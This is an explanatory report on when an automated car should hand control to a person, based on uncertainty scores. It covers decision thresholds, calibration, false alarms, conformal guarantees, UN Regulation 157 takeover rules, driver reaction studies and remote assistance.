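Suppose the monitor makes a fresh decision at regular intervals. Let *p* be the probability, given the current score, that driving on leads to a harmful failure within the next few seconds, and let *C* be the cost of that failure. The handover has its own cost *h*, which includes the interruption and any danger it creates, such as another car running into a stopped vehicle. It also fails to prevent a share *r* of the failures, for instance because the warning comes too late. The expected cost of driving on is *pC*, and the expected cost of handing over is *h* + *rpC*. Handing over is cheaper when

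$$pC > h + rpC \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{h}{C(1-r)}$$

If a failure is 10,000 times as bad as a handover and *r* is 0.2, the car should hand over when *p* exceeds 1 in 8,000. If *r* is 0.9, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000, because a handover that is less likely to help is justified only when failure is more likely. If *h* is at least *C*(1 − *r*), no value of *p* justifies a handover, and the car needs some other response, such as hard braking.

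The same comparison can be used to choose between two kinds of handover. Suppose a takeover request costs 1 unit and prevents 60% of failures, an MRM costs 5 units and prevents 90%, and a failure costs 10,000 units. The request is worth making when *p* exceeds 1 in 6,000, and the MRM is better above 1 in 750. These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to agree on. They also change during a drive, since *r* rises as the car gets closer to an obstacle.

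Research on runtime monitors uses much the same quantity. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define risk as the probability that a system violates a safety requirement within a fixed number of steps. Their monitor raises an alarm when its estimate of this risk exceeds a threshold. They note that risk usually also includes the impact of the violation, which corresponds to *C* here. To err on the high side, the monitor considers a range of plausible models of the system and uses the highest risk among them.

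An epistemic score alone isn't enough to estimate *p*. Suppose spray hides the edge of the road at a place where people often cross. The network was trained on many such scenes, so its epistemic uncertainty is low, but the chance of hitting someone might be 1 in 500. A strange sculpture behind a crash barrier might produce very high epistemic uncertainty but a *p* of only 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of 1 in 8,000, the car should hand over in the spray but not for the sculpture. A monitor that used only epistemic uncertainty would do the opposite. *p* also depends on aleatoric uncertainty, the car's speed and the object's position.

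In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car that gets advice from an expert program when either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeds its threshold. One reason they include aleatoric uncertainty is that a junction with a blocked view is risky however often the car has seen it. They set each threshold at a percentile of recent uncertainty values, because the scale of the values changes as the network learns. This would be a poor rule for handovers on the road, because it fixes how often alarms occur without controlling the risk. A threshold at the 95th percentile triggers roughly 5% of the time, whether the car is on an empty motorway or in a snowstorm.

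### From a score to a failure probability

To get *p* from an uncertainty score, engineers need recordings in which they know both the score and whether a failure followed. The simplest method sorts the recordings by score, divides them into groups and counts the failures in each group. A smoother alternative fits a logistic curve:

$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bu)}}, \qquad u^{*} = \frac{1}{b}\left[\ln\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}} - a\right]$$

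Here *u* is the score, *a* and *b* are fitted numbers, and *u*\* is the uncertainty threshold for a chosen probability *p*\*. With *a* = −10 and *b* = 8, a *p*\* of 1 in 8,000 gives a threshold of about 0.13. If failures were ten times as harmful, *p*\* would be 1 in 80,000 and the threshold would fall below zero, so the car would hand over all the time. This happens because the network fails about once in 22,000 decisions even when its uncertainty is zero, which is already more often than *p*\* allows.

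The curve can take several inputs, such as epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and speed, each with its own coefficient. It can also correct a badly scaled score, so *p* may be well calibrated even if the epistemic estimate fails the test for second-order calibration. But a logistic curve with one input ranks the scenes in the same order as the score, so if the overturned trailer has a low score, it also gets a low *p*.

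Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg, ran an unusually large test of such a mapping in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained a driving network by self-play, in which copies of the network drive among each other in a simulator. They rewarded half of the copies for increasing their neighbours' epistemic uncertainty, which exposed the others to difficult traffic. They measured this uncertainty with five passes of Monte Carlo dropout, adding the passes' disagreement over which action to take to their disagreement over how well the situation would turn out.

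Marvi and colleagues then tested the trained network on 10,000 maps from Waymo data that it had not trained on, which gave about 113,000 agent-level episodes (one simulated vehicle in one scenario). An episode counted as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily with uncertainty, from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth of episodes to 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. They also fitted a logistic curve to 1,000 of the training maps and applied it to the test maps. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates, was 0.014.

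This is good evidence that dropout uncertainty can rank driving situations by difficulty. The calibration result is weaker than it looks, because an error of 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, is larger than the safest group's entire failure rate. A model that assigned every episode the average failure rate could have an even smaller error, so the figure is informative only alongside the spread in failure rates between groups. The safest group also failed about 80 times as often as a threshold of 1 in 8,000 would allow. To apply the decision rule in a real car, engineers would need accurate probabilities far below 1%, and this test provides little evidence of accuracy in that range.

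Marvi and colleagues also do not state whether an episode's uncertainty value comes only from moments before the failure. If it includes moments during or after a collision, part of the relationship between uncertainty and failure appears too late to serve as a warning.

The held-out maps have new road layouts, but they come from the same data collection and run in the same simulator. The network receives the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles directly, so the test includes no camera images and no perception errors, such as a trailer misread as sky. The surrounding vehicles are copies of the same network, so the test doesn't cover human drivers. Marvi and colleagues also ran the network on two other driving datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, but they report how well it drove and give no calibration results for them.

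### Predicting failures directly

If the decision rule needs a failure probability, a manufacturer could skip epistemic uncertainty and train a second network to predict failures. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) tried this in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which they called the first attempt to predict the failures of automated driving models. They split about 150,000 camera sequences from Swiss roads into three equal parts. On the first part, they trained a network to predict the driver's steering angle and speed. They then ran it on the second part, recorded where it went wrong, and trained a failure predictor on those records. They used the third part for testing. The split matters because a network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data, so a failure predictor trained on the same data would learn from an unrealistically low failure rate.

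They counted a failure when the network's steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds. The strictest definition allowed differences of 5 degrees in steering-wheel angle and 2 km/h in speed, and the loosest allowed 10 degrees and 5 km/h. They then compared three ways to allocate a fixed amount of human driving: handing over the scenes with the highest predicted failure, handing over those with the highest dropout uncertainty, and handing over at regular intervals.

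The trained predictor did better than both alternatives, but Hecker and colleagues give figures only for the comparison with regular intervals. When a person did a quarter of the driving, the safety gain was 19% under the strictest definition and 154% under the loosest. They don't define the gain, but it probably compares the numbers of remaining failures. If so, regular handovers would leave 75% of the failures, and the predictor would leave about 63% under the strictest definition and 30% under the loosest.

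A manufacturer can also set the threshold by fixing the share of scenes the car hands over. If the car hands over the riskiest quarter, the failure probability at the cut-off is the *p*\* that the manufacturer has implicitly chosen, even if no one has worked out the costs. The experiment also assumes that every handover is instant and successful, which is equivalent to setting *r* to zero.

Dropout may have done worse than the predictor here because the driving network did not know the route. The network often failed at junctions, where the driver might turn either way. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so a good epistemic estimate should be low there, but the predictor could still learn that junctions are risky. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well dropout measured epistemic uncertainty, but it does support using failure probability as the trigger.

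A newer comparison had similar results. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors for VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images, on 5,119 frames from nuScenes. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. Some monitors measured how unusual the network's internal features were compared with those in training, while others had learned from recorded failures.

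| Information used by the monitor | Trained on failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features | No | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | No | 0.526 |
| Internal planning features | Yes | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, planned path and driving command | Yes | 0.900 |
| Planning features plus the car's motion, planned path and command | Yes | 0.890 |

The two novelty scores were close to random guessing. The best monitor used none of the network's internal features, and adding them brought no measurable improvement. Rejecting the 20% of frames that this monitor rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest from 31.4% to 17.1%. In a second task, drawing lane maps, novelty scores did better (0.636 to 0.729) but still scored lower than a monitor trained on the network's outputs (0.825).

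These results do not cover evidential or dropout uncertainty. The definition of failure also favours the monitor that scored best, because that monitor sees the planned path and failure is defined as a deviation in that path. When failure was defined more physically, as passing within a metre of another road user, no monitor exceeded 0.705. Most of the frames came from fairly ordinary driving, and a predictor trained on such driving could still miss the overturned trailer, the kind of case for which researchers proposed epistemic uncertainty. A sensible design might give the failure predictor an epistemic score as one of its inputs. Developers could then test whether the score improves the predictions, as Advani and colleagues did with internal features.

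Uncertainty in the planner's choices may be more useful than unfamiliarity. *Centaur* (2025) measured how widely a planner spread its probability across groups of similar candidate paths. A threshold on this measure caught 62.8% of the frames in which the planner would fail. It outperformed the other uncertainty measures tested but still missed more than a third of the failures.

### False alarms by the hour

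A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce frequent false alarms on the road. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly fires on 1 safe frame in 10,000, and the frames are independent, there are 3.6 false alarms an hour.

Suppose the network has one real insufficiency, such as the misread trailer, per 100 hours of driving, and the monitor detects 90% of such cases. Over 100 hours the monitor raises about 360 false alarms and on average 0.9 real ones, so about 1 alarm in 400 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 frame in 4 million.

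A monitor with one real alarm in 400 could still be acceptable if the car only slowed down a little in response. By the decision rule, an alarm justifies a handover if the failure probability after an alarm, here 1/400, is above *h*/(*C*(1 − *r*)). It is above the first example's threshold of 1 in 8,000. But a person asked to take over unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour might start to ignore the requests, and *r* would then no longer be 0.2. The rule's inputs therefore depend on the alarm rate that the rule produces.

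Real driving data show how hard it is to detect many events with few false alarms. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded everyday driving with Level 2 assistance and trained models to predict when drivers would take back control. Their test data came from a set of 162 hours with 1,793 takeovers, so takeovers were far more common than one in 100 hours. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of them. When the researchers hid the driver's braking, accelerating and steering from the models and ended each recording at least a second before the takeover, no model caught more than 2%, so the 28% came largely from recognising takeovers that had already begun. A failure monitor might do better, because a driver's decision to take over is a different target from a network's failure, and some takeovers have nothing to do with the road.

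### Waiting for the warning to persist

Engineers can reduce false alarms by acting only if the score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row. How much this helps depends on whether errors in different frames are independent. If they are, and 1 in 10,000 frames has a false warning, the chance of three false warnings in a row is 1 in a trillion, and false alarms almost disappear. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes a false warning in one frame will probably cause another in the next. The table compares independent false warnings with ones that come in bursts of 10 frames on average, where each warning has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. In both cases, 1 in 10,000 frames has a false warning.

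| Frames required | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, in bursts | Added delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.36 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 0.32 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 3 | almost none | 0.29 | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| 10 | almost none | 0.14 | 0.9 s | 27 m |
| 45 | almost none | 0.0035 | 4.4 s | 132 m |

When false alarms come in bursts, requiring a warning to last three frames removes only a fifth of them. Removing 99% takes 45 frames, and in that time the car travels farther than the 100-metre range of its lidar. Manufacturers would therefore need to measure how long false warnings last before relying on such a rule.

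Requiring consecutive warnings can also delay or prevent a response to a real hazard. If the monitor has an independent 90% chance of detecting the hazard in each frame, the first three frames all exceed the threshold only 73% of the time, and otherwise the count starts again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated case in which an uncertainty monitor needed three consecutive warnings to intervene, the warnings did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian in its lane. Three other safety systems avoided the collision, including one that checked the planned path for conflicts regardless of uncertainty. This is a single case chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often persistence rules fail.

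A more flexible method adds up evidence over time. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned function whose expected value should not rise as long as a system behaves as its designers assumed. Their evidence starts at 1. At each step the monitor multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the function rose and at most 1 if it did not, with the size of the factor depending on recent behaviour. If the assumption holds, the expected value of each factor is at most 1 given everything observed so far, and a result called Ville's inequality then gives

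$$P\left(\text{evidence ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

With *α* = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 100, and at most 1% of episodes have a false alarm, however many times the monitor checks. If each episode is an hour's drive, this is at most one false alarm per 100 hours on average, compared with 360 in the frame-by-frame example. The bound holds even if consecutive frames are not independent.

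Cao and colleagues let the designer change the alarm level over the course of an episode, but this doesn't remove the delay. Their patient setting starts at about 55 times the normal level and falls to normal by the end, which suits systems with harmless early disturbances. An impatient setting starts at about a third of the normal level and reacts sooner, but it raises the limit on false alarms from 1% to about 2.7%. The method guarantees nothing about detection, and a system can move towards danger without triggering an alarm. To use the method with epistemic uncertainty, engineers would have to turn the uncertainty score into a factor and prove that its expected value stays at or below 1 in ordinary driving, which Cao and colleagues did not attempt.

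### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on test data may have worked partly by luck, especially if someone tried many thresholds and kept the best. Two statistical methods account for this and give a guarantee from a finite number of examples. Both start with a trained network and a score, which need not be calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that they control risk regardless of how well the original model fits. If the score is poor, however, the system can meet the risk target only by handing over very often.

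Both need a calibration set of *n* scenes that were not used in training. For each scene, the engineers record the score and whether the network failed. At a threshold *t*, the loss is 1 if the network failed and the score was below *t*, and 0 otherwise. The risk *R*(*t*) is the expected loss, which is the probability that the network fails on the next scene without a handover. The manufacturer sets a limit *α* on this risk.

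*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) uses the fact that raising the threshold can only add missed failures. The procedure is short:

1. List the possible thresholds and count the missed failures at each one.
2. Add one to each count, as if the next scene were certain to be a miss, and divide by *n* + 1.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is at most *α*.

$$\hat{t} = \max\left\{t : \frac{\text{misses}(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

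The guarantee is that the risk is at most *α* on average over random draws of both the calibration scenes and the next scene. An unlucky calibration set can therefore still produce a threshold with a risk above *α*. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the next scene is as likely as any calibration scene to have appeared in any position in the sequence.

*Learn then Test* (2021) addresses that by treating the choice as a series of hypothesis tests:

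1. Fix a list of thresholds, the risk limit *α* and a tolerated error probability *δ* before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, assume that its true risk is above *α*.
3. Calculate how probable it would be to see so few misses if the risk were exactly *α*. For *k* misses in *n* independent scenes, this is the probability that a binomial variable with parameters *n* and *α* is at most *k*.
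4. Accept the threshold if this probability is small enough, with a correction for having run several tests. One correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. Another tests them in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full *δ*, and stops at the first that fails.
5. Choose any accepted threshold, for example the one with the fewest handovers.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen threshold has a risk of at most *α*. This is a stronger promise, and it costs more data. For 10,000 calibration scenes, a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 and a *δ* of 0.05, the methods allow the following numbers of misses:

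| Method | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 4 |
| Learn then Test, *δ* divided among 100 thresholds | 1 |

Even with no misses, conformal risk control needs 999 scenes to support this one-in-a-thousand limit, and Learn then Test with fixed-order testing needs nearly 3,000. For a limit of one in a million, both methods need about a thousand times as many scenes.

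So far, the loss has ignored false alarms. A manufacturer who wants to control the total cost in the decision rule must also count unnecessary handovers. As the threshold rises, these decrease but misses increase, so the total can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that its guarantee can then fail, with the expected loss arbitrarily close to its maximum. The paper proposes replacing the loss with one that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, which works well only if the original nearly does so already.

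Later work relaxes this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one extra scene should hardly change the chosen threshold, and that losses which move in one direction are a special case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that, with a finite list of *m* thresholds, the risk can exceed *α* by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. This is about 0.02 for *m* = 100 thresholds and *n* = 10,000 scenes, which might be tolerable for a 10% limit on unnecessary handovers but is twenty times a missed-failure limit of 1 in 1,000.

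Learn then Test doesn't need the loss to move in one direction as the threshold rises, so it can limit both missed failures and unnecessary handovers. The engineers can require each threshold to pass a separate test for each kind of mistake. If no threshold passes both, the manufacturer can't show on the data available that this score meets both limits, and has to collect more data, improve the score or accept weaker limits.

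Driving data can easily violate these assumptions. Ten thousand consecutive frames cover less than 17 minutes and contain far fewer than 10,000 independent scenes, so it is usually safer to treat each drive as one sample. If engineers adjust the network or the score after looking at the results, they need a new calibration set. The failure labels also have to be correct. If no one noticed a trailer in the recordings, that scene is counted as correctly handled. Future drives have to come from the same distribution as the calibration drives, so neither guarantee automatically holds when the road changes.

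The guarantee also averages over all scenes. A threshold could meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 overall while missing every failure in heavy rain, if heavy rain is rare enough. Engineers usually record calibration drives without handovers, so the data show how many failures would have triggered a handover, but not how many of those handovers would have worked. The value of *r* therefore has to come from experiments with drivers and stopping manoeuvres.

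## Can a human take over in time?

Whether a person can take over in time depends largely on how far ahead the car detects the problem. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it reaches an overturned trailer at the edge of a 150-metre sensor range in just over four seconds. The UN rules for Level 3 cars give the user at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the request starts when the trailer comes into range, the user will almost certainly respond too late, and the car has to brake by itself. The user is more likely to respond in time to problems that build up over a longer stretch of road, such as worsening rain.

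### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. The systems may operate only on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The current series of amendments came into force in January 2023. The later supplements summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) do not change the rules on takeover requests, and neither does a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) that is due for a vote in March 2027.

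The cause of a request determines when it has to start.

| Cause | Start of the request |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the user does nothing |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry | On detection |
| Failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation | Immediately on detection |
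| User leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt | On detection |
| System can't confirm that the user is available | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |

To count the user as available, the system needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Once a request starts, the regulation sets out three steps:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it stops only if the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks the lane.
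2. After four seconds at the latest, the signal becomes more urgent and includes a vibration.
3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car starts an MRM if the user has not responded. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may start the MRM immediately.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². A takeover request for a motorway exit therefore has to start at least 524 metres before the exit, about three and a half times the 150-metre detection range the regulation requires at that speed.

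The regulation does not rely on the user to avoid obstacles. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane from any speed at which the system operates. If a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steer around the obstacle.

The regulation's examples of unplanned events do not include a perception network's uncertainty. A manufacturer could still use it as a trigger, because manufacturers themselves declare which types of situation lead to a takeover request. The car's event recorder would probably log such a request as an unplanned event, the same category as roadworks, so an investigator would need a separate record to find out how often uncertainty had caused a request.

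### The trailer at 130 km/h

The timeline below assumes that the car neither brakes nor steers around the trailer.

| Time | Event | Distance to the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Trailer enters the 150-metre sensor range | 150 m |
| 0.25 s | Uncertainty has been above the threshold for three frames, and the request sounds | 141 m |
| 0.54 s | Last moment at which braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in time | 130 m |
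| 2.25 s | User has hands on the wheel | 69 m |
| 3.75 s | User understands the scene well enough for a considered decision | 15 m |
| 4.15 s | Car reaches the trailer | 0 m |
| 4.25 s | Latest time for the request to become more urgent | 3 m past |
| 10.25 s | Earliest start of an MRM | 220 m past |

The first quarter of a second is 0.05 seconds for one evidential pass plus 0.2 seconds for a rule that requires three consecutive warnings. It is optimistic to assume that uncertainty rises as soon as the trailer comes into range, because a distant object fills only a few pixels. The two seconds the user takes to grip the wheel are also assumed, and someone with a book in their lap might take longer. The 3.5 seconds from the request to a considered decision come from simulator experiments that Zhang, Hong and colleagues describe in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025).

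When the user's hands reach the wheel, the car would have to brake at about 9.5 m/s² to stop in the remaining 69 metres. That is close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road, and harder than it can brake on a wet one. The user might still swerve, but would have to do so before working out what the object is or whether the next lane is free.

In heavy rain the car would drive slower than 130 km/h, because the regulation requires it to adapt its speed to the weather. But the required detection range also falls with speed, to 90 metres at 100 km/h and 60 metres at 80 km/h. A car with only the minimum range would reach the trailer 3.2 seconds after detecting it at 100 km/h and 2.7 seconds after at 80 km/h, sooner than at 130 km/h. If a car at 80 km/h could still detect the trailer at 150 metres, its user would have nearly seven seconds.

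If the car brakes moderately, at 3 m/s², from the moment the request sounds, it reaches the trailer only about a second later, but at 77 km/h instead of 130. The lower speed probably helps more than the extra second.

An uncertainty estimate could give the user enough notice if it rose before the car met any particular hazard. Suppose spray and an unfamiliar road surface raise the average uncertainty over a kilometre of motorway. At 130 km/h the car takes 28 seconds to cover that distance, so a takeover request near the start would leave time for the full ten seconds and an MRM. The driving benchmarks described earlier do not show whether evidential uncertainty rises this early.

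### What triggers a handover in Level 3 cars

The published triggers in approved Level 3 cars are much simpler than an uncertainty estimate. According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot works on motorways at up to 95 km/h, in good weather and with another vehicle ahead. If any of these conditions ends, or the car leaves the motorway, the user must take over within ten seconds. At 95 km/h the car covers 264 metres in that time. The vehicle ahead also provides some protection against an overturned trailer, because its driver would meet the trailer first and brake or swerve.

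The American version had tighter limits. It could drive at up to 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), and only on specific highways in ideal weather, according to *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ that draws on Reuters. The article also quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who says that a Level 3 car at its limits must keep driving for the length of a football field, at least six seconds and probably much longer. At the American system's top speed, a car covers 107 metres in six seconds, about the length of a football field. At 130 km/h, it covers 217 metres.

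None of these accounts mentions an uncertainty estimate, although a manufacturer could use one internally without publishing it. There may soon be few such cars to learn from. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz was likely to drop Drive Pilot from the S-Class and EQS this year. The reasons were mainly commercial, but the report also says that customers were disappointed by how regularly the systems deactivated. Some executives and experts quoted in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) call handing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe. However, Ford plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the speed used in the timeline.

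A mandatory Chinese standard due to take effect in July 2027 will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver can take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026).

### First action and control

Takeover time usually means the time until the driver first acts, such as by gripping the wheel or touching the brake. The driver may need much longer to control the car well. The time to reach good control matters more for the decision rule in the last section, which depends on the share of failures that a handover does not prevent.

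Under the UN rules, the system checks for something close to the first. During a request, it may switch itself off when the user has taken hold of the wheel and shows one sign of attention, such as looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. These signs show where the user is looking, which is easier to measure than whether they have understood the scene. In the timeline, a user could pass this check after 2.25 seconds, 1.5 seconds before they are ready to make a considered decision. The car would then stop steering for them. Its separate emergency braking would stay on, but it might also fail to react to a trailer it does not recognise.

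In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured takeovers, although with a Level 2 system, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road. They put 48 people aged 23 to 42 in a driving simulator and showed each six silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and issues no takeover request. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a parked car pulling out. The first visible sign of each hazard came roughly ten seconds before the collision. A takeover counted as successful if, within that window, the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of its travel.

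Drivers took over in about 85% of the 218 events in the results, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare (standard deviation 1.0 second, maximum 5.8 seconds), apparently measured back from the moment of collision. These margins show how late people act when they are waiting for the car to respond first. They do not show that people needed nine seconds to react, because for much of the window drivers had no clear reason to doubt that the car would cope. The odds of taking over in time were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. A dark trailer in heavy rain resembles the harder conditions.

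The simulator paused as soon as a driver took over, and the drive then skipped to the next part. The 85% therefore counts first actions and doesn't show how many of these drivers would have avoided the collision. Wang and colleagues review older experiments on how well drivers control the car. After silent lane-keeping failures, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than when they had been driving manually all along.

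Zhang and colleagues studied how people decide whether to follow a car's suggestions, a decision that comes before steering or braking. They asked 315 people to rate how much they would gain or lose by following or rejecting suggestions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. In two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, they then varied the accuracy of the suggestions and the time available. With more than 3.5 seconds, people's choices came close to the best ones given their own ratings and the car's accuracy. With less time, people fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding the possible collision whatever the car suggested.

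Such caution could help in front of a trailer if it leads to braking rather than swerving into an occupied lane, which would also avoid the trailer. The experiment judged decisions by the participants' own values, not by what happened to the car, so the 3.5 seconds are not a safety limit. A Level 3 user who has been reading would probably need longer, because they first have to look up.

### Showing people the car's uncertainty

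If ten seconds is too short, the car could give an earlier and milder warning. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), tests this idea in an online study with 60 participants, who experienced simulated takeover requests in different traffic and with different distracting tasks. In some scenarios, an uncertainty alert came before the request to prepare them for it.

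Participants rated scenarios with the alert higher for notice time, preparedness and warning effectiveness. They understood the reason for the request better and found its timing more appropriate. Their trust, tiredness and stress made less difference when they had the alert. Switching away from a very distracting task was still hard, and the alert made it only modestly easier.

These are mostly ratings, and people may feel better prepared without steering any better. An online study can't show how well someone would control a moving car. It also does not test whether a network's uncertainty would rise early enough to trigger the alert that people are responding to. For the trailer it probably would not, because the network has no information about the trailer until the trailer comes into range. An early alert suits gradual changes, such as thickening spray. It could have a lower uncertainty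 threshold than the takeover request, because an unnecessary glance at the road is less disruptive than an unnecessary takeover.

Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of display, which showed drivers what the car had detected and what it planned to do. The 48 drivers were divided among four versions, projected onto the view ahead:

- The control group had no extra information.
- One group had coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected.
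- Another had a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds.
- The last group had both the boxes and the line.

During a silent failure, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight into it, so an attentive driver could notice the mistake even though the car gave no alarm.

The boxes raised drivers' situation awareness by 0.6 points over the control group, on a questionnaire with an average score of 5.2. The combined display did not raise awareness significantly, and drivers who had it scored 0.45 points lower than those with the boxes alone. But it raised trust the most, by 21 points, on a measure with an average score of 46. The planned path alone raised trust by 16 points. These drivers trusted the car more even though it kept missing hazards during the drive, which is an awkward result for a display meant to help with failures.

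The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. But drivers with better awareness took over more often, and a further analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness. The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a direct benefit. The researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

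None of these displays showed uncertainty. Wang and colleagues left out the network's numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers. A number would also be hard to use in the seconds after a takeover request. Highlighting the part of the road where the network has little evidence might be more useful, because it would show the user where to look first. This could shorten the time between gripping the wheel and understanding the scene. It would not help with a trailer that the network confidently classifies as road. A Level 3 user who is reading would also not see the display until the request sounded.

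### When most requests are false

The last section's example had 3.6 false alarms an hour and one real alarm in 400. Zhang and colleagues' model gives one way to think about how a person might respond to such requests. Let *p* be the probability that a request is justified. The expected value of an action is

$$V = p\,G_{\text{justified}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{false}}$$

where each *G* is the gain or loss that the person expects from that action in that case. Suppose someone rates braking for a real obstacle at +8, braking for nothing at −2, ignoring a real obstacle at −10 and ignoring a false request at +1. Braking then has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 1 in 7. At 1 in 400, a person with these values would do best to ignore the request.

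These ratings are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how bad the person thinks a collision is. Someone who thinks a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an interruption, as in the earlier decision rule, should still respond at 1 in 400. The manufacturer and the user may therefore disagree about the same request, even if both know the false-alarm rate. A user who has never had a collision in the car may also give little weight to the possibility of one.

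Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were told the car's accuracy at the start, whereas a real user would learn it over weeks of requests with nothing visible on the road. To measure the effect on trust and response, researchers would have to let people drive for that long with a known rate of false requests, then test them with a real hazard. Frequent false requests might lead some users to ignore the car. Others might brake hard for nothing, since people with little time tended towards caution whatever the car suggested.

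Under the UN rules, if the user ignores a request for ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre and stop on the motorway. The system switches off at the end of the manoeuvre, and the user can't reactivate it until they restart the car. So a user who has learned to ignore false requests could end up stationary in traffic, even if there was no hazard.

### Remote staff

The other person who could receive a handover is a remote worker. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that robotaxi operators worldwide use remote staff to varying degrees to monitor and control vehicles. At Waymo, "fleet response" agents answer queries the driving software sends when it encounters a particular situation. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, an unsigned repost of a news article, these agents receive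 live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect.

At 130 km/h, remote staff would have less time to react than the person in the car, because the video delay and the time taken to open the request would use up part of the four seconds before the car reaches the trailer. They would also lack the feel of the road and a direct view to the sides. Their help is more useful once the car has stopped or is moving slowly. A remote assistant could then confirm that the trailer blocks the lane and tell the car whether it may use the hard shoulder.

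This kind of handover also avoids having to wake or distract a passenger. But unlike a handover to someone in the driver's seat, it needs a working data connection and a free member of staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

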